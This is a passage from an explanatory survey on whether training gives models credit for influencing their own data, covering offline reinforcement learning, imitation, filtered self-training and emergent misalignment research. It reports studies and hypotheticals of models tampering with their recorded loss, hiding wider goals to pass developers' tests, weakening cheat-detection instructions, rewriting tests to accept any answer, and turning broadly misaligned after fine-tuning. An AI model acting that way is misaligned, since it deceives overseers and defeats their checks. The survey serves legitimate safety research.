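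Demski returned to the subject in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, whose characters argue about a company's prediction machine. One of them, an economist, compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects. If parts of a network compete in a similar way, a part that caused a surprising event would defeat the parasites, because only that part would have foreseen it. Demski offered the idea as speculation, and it is unclear whether any real training method works like this.

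### Learning from data that already exist

Another argument for safety doesn't depend on parasites. When a language model trains by guessing the next word of an old document, the word is already in the file, so the model has no incentive to influence it, just as the rain forecaster has none. The argument covers any training in which the answers exist before the model responds, provided its responses don't determine what it trains on next.

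In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that training might produce a model with the internal goal of keeping the *recorded* loss low. If it became capable enough, the model could output text that exploits a flaw in the training software and overwrites the record. Another participant thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed understanding of the computer, and training tends to find simpler goals. Dai answered that the simpler goals would perform worse if the training data were varied enough. Demski accepted that a model that considers only one question at a time might still tamper with the answer to that question.

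The way software computes gradients provides some protection, because it differentiates the formula for the loss, not the number stored in memory. If a model's output happened to corrupt that number, the gradient would not push the model toward corrupting it again. A method that tries several models and keeps the one with the lowest recorded loss lacks this protection. It would keep a model that lowered its recorded loss by corrupting it, just as population-based training kept the learners that had improved their own situations.

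These arguments also do not rule out harmful influence that no part of training rewards. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for asthma patients. The risk was low in the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the model's predictions would put them in danger, even though training had not rewarded the model for that effect.

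### Checkpoints, settings and products

Outer loops also exist outside the training code. Engineers choose between different settings and between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and companies withdraw products that do badly. As with the ten recommenders trained on a frozen click log, such a choice can give credit for influence if it depends on results after release, but not if it depends only on a fixed set of old examples.

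Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences beyond what Carlsmith calls the "incentivized episode." This period needn't match what programmers call an episode. In one of his examples, developers train 1,000 agents to play the video game StarCraft, let each play 100 games, and keep the one that does best in the last game. A programmer might call each game an episode, but selection would favor an agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one.

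Carlsmith thinks that informal outer loops, such as researchers trying out algorithms and keeping what works, are usually weak enough to ignore compared with gradient descent. *Non-myopia stories* also describes tuning settings as fairly weak selection, and says it is unclear whether it is strong enough to matter. The unit tests give this view some support, since population-based training produced much cooperation only with large populations and short intervals. A team that compares ten versions of a recommender twice a year selects far less often. But its recommenders may be much more capable than those in the simulation, where the effect appeared only in the more accurate recommenders.

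When people choose between finished models, even a sensible-looking rule can favor behavior that they didn't intend and can't detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrates this with models that can cheat on their tasks, for instance by rewriting a test so that it accepts any answer. Its hypothetical developers can detect only one kind of cheating, and they choose the model with the highest score after subtracting twice its rate of detectable cheating. Among models not trained with the paper's own method, they would choose one that cheats in 28% of its attempts. The cheating happens within a single task, so the result doesn't bear on influence over later data.

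Commercial selection could work in a similar way. Suppose a news site tests two recommenders against each other and keeps the one that gets more clicks. If each reader stays with the same recommender for the whole test, a recommender that makes its readers more likely to click gets all the extra clicks. If the site picks a recommender at random on every visit, both get some of the extra clicks, and the advantage shrinks. This randomization is a form of context swapping, but it would also hide the benefits of a recommender that readers come to trust over time, which the site may well want to measure.

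People can even give credit for influence that hasn't happened yet. *Non-myopia stories* describes a programming assistant whose reward for each new feature depends on a human judge's guess about how many users the feature will attract. The episode ends long before any users arrive, but the assistant can score well by predicting what will make the company grow and choosing features to match. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that deliberately relies on this kind of foresight from an overseer while limiting the learner's own optimization to the short term.

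A more recent post, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, considers models that have come to value reward itself. Some might want reward only in the current training episode, while others might want it for every copy of themselves. Training may do nothing to remove the wider goal if episodes are isolated from each other, but it can work against that goal if they interact. For example, a model that helps another copy with its part of a shared program may neglect its own part and score lower.

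A model that wants reward for all its copies could also learn to hide this during training, so that training doesn't change its goal. The post argues that developers' tests might then favor it over a model with the narrower goal, because it has a reason to pass them and reach deployment. As evidence for the wider goal, the post cites a model that was asked to write instructions for detecting cheating and subtly weakened them, although nobody would apply them to its current task. The post acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because researchers had built that model specifically to cheat.

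For near-future models that pursue reward, the post gives a 55% chance that they want it only in the current episode. It gives a 25% chance that they have a wider goal and protect it by hiding it, and a 20% chance that they have a wider goal but don't protect it. These are one team's tentative judgments, and they depend heavily on how strongly episodes will interact in future training.

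## Can training on a fixed dataset produce a system that steers the world?

A recommender can learn to steer its readers from a fixed dataset. Training can use recorded rewards to pick out the choices that led to high returns, or it can teach the recommender to copy the recorded behaviour of people or programs that already pursue goals. Neither method needs the outer loops that gave credit for influence in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

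### Rewards in an old log

Researchers call it offline reinforcement learning when a program learns a policy from a fixed log of actions and rewards. Suppose that last year's recommender tossed a coin between the summary, which brings the reader back for a certain click, and the teaser, which gets a click with probability 0.4 and loses the reader. A typical log of 1,000 readers looks like this:

| First story | Readers | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
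|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Teaser | 500 | 200 | 300 |

From this log, engineers can estimate what a new policy would earn without running it. They use importance weighting, which multiplies each record by its probability under the new policy and divides by its probability under the old one:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ; old) · [P(τ; θ) / P(τ; old)] · R(τ)

The readers' reactions contribute the same factors to both probabilities and cancel, so the engineers only need to know how likely each policy was to choose each story. If the new policy shows the summary with probability p, a summary record has a weight of p/0.5 and a teaser record has a weight of (1 − p)/0.5. The weighted average return is

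[500 · 2p + 200 · 2(1 − p)] / 1000 = 0.4 + 0.6p

This is the expected return that live training would maximize, with the same slope of 0.6. Training on the log therefore also produces a recommender that always shows the summary. The sampling distribution is fixed, because the coin tosses have already happened, but the objective distribution still depends on the new policy.

With the log as the data, θ appears only in the weights, so the whole gradient is a loss term. Yet the gradient favours the summary because the summary brought readers back. The new recommender has not yet interacted with readers, so it gets no credit for its own influence. Training instead rewards it for choosing actions that influenced readers when another program took them, though that program wasn't designed to steer anyone either.

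The log has to connect each choice with its later effects. If the engineers stored every visit as a separate record, the summary would appear to produce no reward, and training would favour the teaser. The log also has to contain the steering action. If the old recommender had shown the summary to one reader in a thousand, each record of it would have a weight of 1,000 in the estimate for a policy that always shows it. Long episodes produce even larger weights, because the weights for each choice are multiplied together. If coin tosses had decided 30 stories for each reader, only about one reader in a billion would have received the exact sequence that a given fixed policy prescribes.

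Methods based on action values avoid these long products by learning from one step at a time. They train an estimate of Q to match the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action (Robohub, *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?*, 2020). In the log, a return visit is worth 1, so the estimate for the summary moves toward 0 + 1. Such a learner can also combine steps from different readers. If one reader's record shows how to turn a casual visitor into a daily one, and another's shows how to sell a subscription to a daily visitor, it can learn to do both in a row, even if no reader in the log went through both.

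The Robohub article cites experiments in which Q-learning seemed to work best on data spread evenly over all states and actions, rather than on fresh data from the current policy. But an offline learner can't test its estimates by acting. In a one-step problem, a live learner that overrates an action will try it, get a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't make that correction, and its mistake can spread to the estimates for earlier states. It may therefore steer badly, or toward a result that it can't reach.

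### Asking a predictor for a high return

Ordinary supervised learning on the same log can produce a system that steers the world. A return-conditioned model learns to predict each action from the situation and the episode's eventual return. It is trained with log loss, which doesn't rank high returns above low ones. To use the model, someone enters a high return as if it had already happened and carries out the predicted action.

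In the log, 700 readers had a return of 1, and 500 of them had seen the summary. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore shows the summary with probability 500/700, or 0.71. Its average return is 0.83 per reader, compared with 0.70 for the coin tosses. If someone asks the same model for a return of 0, it always shows the teaser. The model learned in training which choices go with which results, and the user's request supplies the goal.

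The model doesn't reach the maximum of 1 because it doesn't separate the effect of a choice from luck. Suppose the teaser works 40% of the time because 40% of readers click on every teaser. If the model is conditioned on a return of 1 and shows a teaser, it will predict a click with certainty, since every teaser in the log with a return of 1 got one. But the chance of a click is still 40%, because conditioning on a return doesn't change the reader. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that conditioning on a goal fails in general for this reason. Choosing the goal is an action, but conditioning treats it as evidence about hidden facts, such as whether this reader clicks on teasers.

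### Copying agents that pursue goals

If last year's recommender had always shown the summary, a model trained to predict its choices would always show it too, even if the file contained no rewards or return visits. Live training or an editor's experience would already have selected the behaviour for its consequences, and the model would copy it.

A crude copy would keep showing the summary even if readers stopped coming back. But if the original adapted its choices to many different audiences, a model may need to reproduce some of that adaptation to predict those choices well. The copy could then pursue the original's goal with audiences that are new to both systems.

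Language models learn from text by people who persuade, plan and sell things. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider models that choose each output only because it is the best prediction, not because it would make later predictions easier. They expect that such models would never turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". They worry most that a model might predict the output of another, dangerous AI system without its users noticing, which they compare to trusting a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. Even so, they think carefully conditioning predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

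### Fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, lets researchers test what a model learns from a fixed dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

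How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In the original study, models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The answers were identical in the datasets with and without a legitimate purpose, so the flawed code alone can't explain the difference. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the gradients that these two datasets produce in an open model and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. What the model learned from an answer seems to have depended on what the answer implied about whoever would give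 it.

The teaching control now looks weaker than it did. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after this training if the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which the teaching version raised misalignment above its starting level, though less than the original version did.

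Replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The affected models had usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often prevented the misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less aligned answers in all four models tested, two GPT models and two large Qwen models.

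Another fixed dataset, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), contains example answers that exploit the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wanted. It has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 coding tasks, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). The other 973 tasks also come with a good-faith answer to the same request, which can serve as a control.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used these data to fine-tune a model on the exploiting answers. On 50 calibration tasks, a judge's average rating of how much the model gamed the task rose by 44 points from 21.7. The model had only been trained to predict answers from something that pursued high task scores, and no update had rewarded it for scoring high on any task itself.

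It is less clear whether this habit leads to wider misbehaviour. In the same experiment, the model and its variants gave misaligned answers to 56 unrelated questions between 0.8% and 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the original model. Taylor and colleagues did find broader misalignment, as Schreiber and Goldstein report, but it was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

An OpenAI team compared fixed and policy-dependent data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The models became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers didn't. The team then trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. This kind of misalignment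 can therefore arise whether or not the training data depend on the learner.

There are two main explanations of what these models learn. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Giordani thinks fine-tuning instead erodes earlier alignment training, because the misaligned model gave harmful sentences about the same probability as the model did before that training. But Wang and colleagues got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, which is hard to explain if losing safety training is the only cause.

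A good test result doesn't guarantee that the problem has gone. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misalignment when a question resembled the coding data. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

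A bad test result does not always mean that the training examples were harmful. In *Position* (2026), a judge rated 5.9% of answers as misaligned from models trained on harmless examples of aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% from models trained on harmless examples of scatological preferences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues ran a larger set of controls. They trained eight open models with log loss on 13 fixed datasets and tested them on 3,202 items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment.

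Most of these experiments measured what a model wrote in a single reply. They are good evidence that a model can learn an agent's dispositions from a fixed dataset, but weaker evidence that it would pursue a goal over many steps.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An imitator may also fail to steer because it treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as if an expert had chosen them. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box that contains it, and a model learns to predict the expert's choice and what is in the box. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. But in its training data, the opened box always contained the prize. So once the model has picked a box, it predicts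 with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is 1/2.

The mistake can build up over time. The paper's other example has five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should make it less confident in machine 3, since a loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on any other. But the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, and an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. The two updates together double the odds that machine 3 is the best.

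This imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. When they stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, so that it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. In causal inference, this is called treating the action as an intervention.

One way to train such a model is to let it act and then ask the expert what the right action would have been. The loss penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The situations in the training data now depend on the model's own actions, so training can correct its errors in the situations it reaches. A stop-gradient on those actions keeps the update from rewarding the model for influencing later situations.

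A log of expert demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model chooses differently from the expert, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record may begin with the model's choice, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that case. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021. A log of choices made by coin toss doesn't mislead a model in this way, because a coin toss gives no clue to where the prize is. The problem also shrinks when the model can see nearly everything the expert saw. It therefore limits imitators mainly in ambiguous situations and offers little protection in others.

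### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they gained it. A system that took total control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator to be a good one. In their view, a reinforcement learner that plans over the long term is different because it is trained to be competent rather than to resemble people.

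Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against this view, several of which involve a goal-directed part hidden inside the imitator. For example, good prediction may require deciding what to think about, and a part that made those decisions might seize resources to predict better. They reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation. The part can explain all its past results without supposing that it can act on the outside world, and that explanation is simpler.

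Another argument is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could make its own plans. They answer that a planner needs someone to give it a goal and a set of possible actions, and that working out a plan isn't the same as carrying it out. The imitator uses its planner to predict which emails a person would send. Nothing connects the planner to an email account or directs it to plan changes to the computer's memory.

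The best-known of the six is about a hidden agent that imitates humans well during training so that it survives to pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter say that such an agent's only useful job in training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. That job takes no intelligence, they argue, so gradient updates would tend to replace the agent with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

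In the remaining arguments, the imitator misunderstands its data. It might conclude that people pursue their goals in the best possible way. The reply is that human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee a result. The imitator might instead conclude that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence, but a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works, so neither could a faithful imitator of that author. Or it might conclude that alien beings are broadcasting its data to manipulate whoever runs it, but this adds a complicated cause to data that have a simpler explanation.

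Earlier work gives the view some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge, its probability is also bounded with the imitator in charge. The imitator asks the demonstrator for help as it learns, though less and less often, so it doesn't learn from a fixed dataset.

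One weakness in the main argument is that no human has had the power to take over the world, so there is little historical evidence of what people would do with it. A model trained on text from millions of people may combine skills that no single person has, and the data don't show how anyone would use that combination. But to cause extinction, the model would have to use those skills in an inhuman way, and the training doesn't push it to do so.

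The argument also covers only imitators of humans. Training text increasingly includes the output of other AI systems, and the fine-tuning experiments show that a few thousand bad examples can change a model's behaviour well beyond the topic of those examples. An imitator also doesn't necessarily restrain a system that developers build on top of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty for straying from a predictive model of trusted behaviour doesn't reliably control an advanced reinforcement learner.

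Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about extinction, an imitator can still steer the world in the ordinary ways people do, such as by flattery, lobbying and deception. A faithful imitator of a con artist, for example, would deceive people.

### A classifier that plays chess

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* regards a chess program as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier trained by log likelihood. One objection is that the two may differ only in what we call them. A classifier trained to rate chess moves could play chess without being changed, if someone always played the move it rated highest.

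The objection is right that the whole system, the classifier together with the rule for using it, steers the game toward a win. But it does so because of the ratings in the training data. If experts rated moves by how often they lead to a win, the ratings already reflect the moves' consequences, much as Q does in offline reinforcement learning. If the data instead gave high ratings to every move that captures a piece, the same training would produce a player that captures pieces and usually loses.

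Suppose the user instead plays the *lowest*-rated move, and three moves have winning chances of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The classifier, trained on the same fixed file, still rates the first move highest, so the user plays the third and will probably lose. A system trained on the results of games played under this rule would learn to rate the first move lowest, so that the user plays it. Training on game results selects for outputs that lead to wins under whatever rule the user follows, while training on the fixed file selects for outputs that match the ratings in the file.

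This difference gives little protection if people simply act on the outputs. Someone who asks a predictor for the best code for a robot and runs it gets a robot that pursues whatever "best" meant in the training data. The difference matters more when the data contain a mistake, or when the system could gain by misleading its user. If the experts had overrated a reckless sacrifice, the classifier would keep recommending it no matter how many games the move lost. The classifier would also gain nothing by misrating a move to steer play toward positions that are easy to rate, unless someone began to score it on positions from its own games.

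## Does the form of the loss matter once the source of the data is held constant?

Scoring the chess classifier on positions from its own games would change the source of its data, even if it still learned by log likelihood. Engineers can also switch the loss from log likelihood to reward without changing the data source. All four combinations of loss and data source are in use.

| | Fixed data | Policy-dependent data |
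|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations | Filtered self-training |
| Reward | Implicit Q-learning, an offline method | GRPO |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a policy gradient method for language models that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. In filtered self-training, a model writes answers, a filter discards the bad ones, and the model trains with log loss on the rest.

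Researchers disagree about whether filtered self-training is supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and the mathematics supports both descriptions. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) counts fitting a robot's recorded actions as supervised learning, even when the robot's own policy collected them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) calls training on a model's own correct answers "1–0 Reinforce" and treats it as a variant of REINFORCE.

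### Dividing by the success rate

Suppose a model answers a maths question and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, and let s be the total probability of all the correct answers. If a correct answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is s, and the policy gradient is

∇s = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

Filtered self-training averages ∇log π(y) over the correct answers only. These make up a share s of all the answers, so the average is

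E[∇log π(y) | y is correct] = ∇s / s = ∇log s

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that log-likelihood training on a model's own successes follows the gradient of the log success probability, which is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. For a single question, the two gradients therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size.

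When there are many questions, dividing by the success rate changes which ones count most. If the model solves one question half the time and another once in a hundred attempts, log loss multiplies the first question's policy gradient by 2 and the second's by 100. A program that draws only a few answers per question can't reach the factor of 100. A theorem in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implies that with 16 answers the factor is about 15, because 85% of the batches for the harder question contain no correct answer.

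That paper turns the policy gradient into this kind of likelihood training by changing one line of code to divide by the number of correct answers instead of the number of all answers. The resulting models were up to 20 times as efficient as models trained with GRPO at turning repeated attempts into a correct answer. Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the form of the loss can affect how well a model learns. Davis and Recht see less value in the logarithm. They point out that a flexible enough model would end up giving only correct answers whether it maximized s, log s or the arcsine of √s, which is the function that GRPO approximately maximizes.

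Neither gradient depends on why an answer counts as correct, just as the recommender's gradient didn't depend on why readers came back, so switching to log likelihood doesn't remove any credit for influence.

### Three rounds of filtering

Say a shop's chatbot has two ways of answering a complaint, A and B, and starts by using each half the time. Customers approve of 90% of the A answers and 30% of the B answers, and the shop keeps the approved ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 450 A's and 150 B's. The model with the lowest log loss on the kept answers uses A 75% of the time. The shop then lets the new model answer complaints, filters again and refits.

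| Rounds completed | Share of answer A | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 88% |

Each round multiplies the odds of A by 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the share of A approaches 100%, just as the diagnosis network approached certainty without its −log q term.

Each round is ordinary supervised learning. The file doesn't change during training, and no update accounts for what the next file will contain. If the shop stopped collecting answers after the first round, the model would stay at 75% however long it trained. The data comes to depend on the model between rounds, when the new model writes the answers for the next file.

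The filter determines the direction in which the model changes. Without it, the next file would contain A and B in the proportions the model already uses, and refitting would change the model only through sampling error. Whether the chatbot gets credit for influencing people therefore depends on what the filter measures.

Suppose the engineers of the recommender from the earlier examples keep every month in which the reader clicked at least once, and train on those months with log loss. The summary always passes this filter, because the reader comes back and clicks, while the teaser passes 40% of the time. If the recommender starts by choosing between the two with equal probability, three rounds of training raise the share of summaries to 71%, 86% and 94%. Minimizing log loss has taught it to bring readers back. If the engineers instead keep only first visits that end in a click, no summary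 passes, and one round of training eliminates summaries. The recommender produces its own data and trains on the same loss in both versions, but only the first version counts clicks on return visits.

*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a current system that trains in roughly this way. An agent that operates a computer trains repeatedly on records of its own attempts that a program has verified. Each round adds its records to the earlier ones and restarts training from the same base model to avoid drift. In the chatbot example, pooling the files would slow the change, giving 75%, 83% and 87% instead of 75%, 90% and 96.4%. After its rounds of training on records, the agent switches to reinforcement learning with rewards from the same kind of verifier.

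### Supervised learning on optimized data

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, present this alternation as a way to understand reinforcement learning in general. On their view, a reinforcement learner looks for a good policy and good data at the same time. Let π(τ) be the probability of an episode τ under the policy, R(τ) its return, and q(τ) any other distribution over episodes. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

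log J ≥ Σ q(τ) · log [π(τ) · R(τ) / q(τ)]

If q stays fixed, the policy affects only the log π(τ) term on the right-hand side, and maximizing that term is supervised learning on data from q. If the policy stays fixed, the best q is proportional to π(τ) · R(τ), which is the policy's current behaviour reweighted by return. For the chatbot's first round, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.3, which normalize to 75% and 25%. The shop's filter was the data step, and refitting was the policy step. The two sides are equal after each data step, so alternating the steps never lowers the expected return if both find their exact optimum.

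Besides filtering, Eysenbach and colleagues discuss relabelling as a way to improve the data. If a robot fails to reach the door and ends up at the window, the record of its movements is still a good example of how to reach the window.

The title accurately describes the policy step, but the data step still favors episodes with high returns, however the policy achieved them. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

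*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) makes a related argument about a single file of filtered data. The new model's expected reward is the average of w · R over answers from the model that generated the data, where w is an answer's importance weight and R is its reward. Because w is never less than 1 + log w, the average of R · (1 + log w) is a lower bound on the expected reward. Fine-tuning on the answers that passed the filter maximizes this bound.

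The bound gets looser as the model diverges from the one that generated the file. The values for the chatbot's first file follow.

| Share of answer A | Approval rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The bound is highest at 75%, so fine-tuning stops there even though customers would approve of more answers at 90%. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly observes that training only on successes keeps a model close to its data, which limits how much the model can improve until it produces new answers.

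Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the old examples as the model changes. Once the chatbot uses A 75% of the time, each kept A gets a weight of 1.5 and each kept B a weight of 0.5. The 450 and 150 answers then count as 675 and 75, and training on them moves the chatbot to using A 90% of the time. This is the same result as a second round, obtained without new answers, provided customers would still react as they did before. The file and the log loss haven't changed, but the objective distribution now changes with the model. In practice, Qin and Springenberg limit how uneven the weights can become.

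### Learning in one's own states from someone else's answers

Training can use policy-dependent data without a filter or a reward. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions, has a well-known weakness. A cloned driver makes a small mistake, arrives somewhere the expert never was, and makes a bigger one. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with this in four steps, as Dinesh Jayaraman's 2023 lecture slides set out:

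1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
2. Run it and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train again.

The loss still compares one action at a time with the expert's. In Jayaraman's example, two drivers are both off by 5 miles per hour, but one is a little slow on a highway and the other rolls forward in a garage instead of backing out. Behaviour cloning may penalize them about equally because the loss doesn't account for an action's consequences. This is a drawback for driving but useful for anyone who wants to avoid rewarding a model for influencing outcomes.

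To see what DAgger leaves out, suppose the expert always turns onto a busy street. The learner finds the busy street hard, and its later losses there add up to 3. On a quiet street they would add up to 1. If the learner turns onto the busy street with probability p, its expected total loss is

−log p + 3p + 1 · (1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5. A learner that got credit for the states it reached would take the wrong turn half the time, because it can match the expert more easily on quiet streets. DAgger's update treats the later states as given, so only −log p pulls on the turn, and p rises to 1. (If the learner could match the expert perfectly everywhere, both later losses would be zero and the conflict would disappear.)

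An outer loop that selected the driver with the lowest total loss on its own trips would restore the credit, because the version with p = 0.5 would have a total loss of 2.69, compared with 3 for the other version.

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A small model, the student, writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, a stronger model, the teacher, gives its own probabilities for the next one, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* contrasts this with reinforcement learning, using an arithmetic problem that the student gets wrong. The reward indicates that 21 is the wrong answer, but not whether the student mixed up the order of operations or miscalculated.

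The student's earlier tokens determine which unfinished answers it has to continue, so its data are policy-dependent. But Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the usual update puts a stop-gradient on the sampling, so the student gets no credit for writing an opening that makes the rest easy to match. They also point out that the update therefore generally isn't the gradient of the reverse divergence between whole answers, although the loss and the divergence can have the same value. Including the missing gradient term would give the student credit for such openings.

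### Experiments that separate the data from the loss

Several groups have tried to find out whether the data or the loss explains the differences between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models. Their experiments measure how well a model learns a new task and how much it forgets of what it could do before. The models had no way to change which questions came next or how the checker judged their answers, so the results can't settle whether either kind of loss gives a model an incentive to influence the world. The results do show that people have often attributed the effects of one part of training to another.

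Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. They ran dozens of versions with different settings and found that, at equal skill on the new task, GRPO caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differ in where the answers come from and in whether the model also learns from wrong answers, so the researchers tested all four combinations on the science questions.

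| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |
| Model's own answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

1–0 Reinforce, which is filtered self-training on constantly refreshed data, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which raises the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The results seemed to depend on the source of the answers and not on whether training used wrong answers.

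Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model learning from its own answers forgets less because it stays closer to where it started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy task with images of digits and clothes. In the toy task, they could also calculate the set of perfectly accurate labels closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on fresh data from the model is therefore one way to limit forgetting, but a well-chosen target distribution can also limit it.

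In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's correct answers to arithmetic puzzles raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Plain REINFORCE also caused no forgetting, but it raised the puzzle score by only 7.5 points, so the model may have retained its other abilities partly because it learned so little.

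Their most useful comparison here keeps the log loss and changes only how often the model writes new answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model wrote once, before training, caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it reached about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning or better, with little or no forgetting. These two setups correspond to the chatbot's one file and its several rounds. *TMS* (2026) likewise reports that supervision updated to keep up with the changing model comes close to reinforcement learning's advantage in retention, without any reward.

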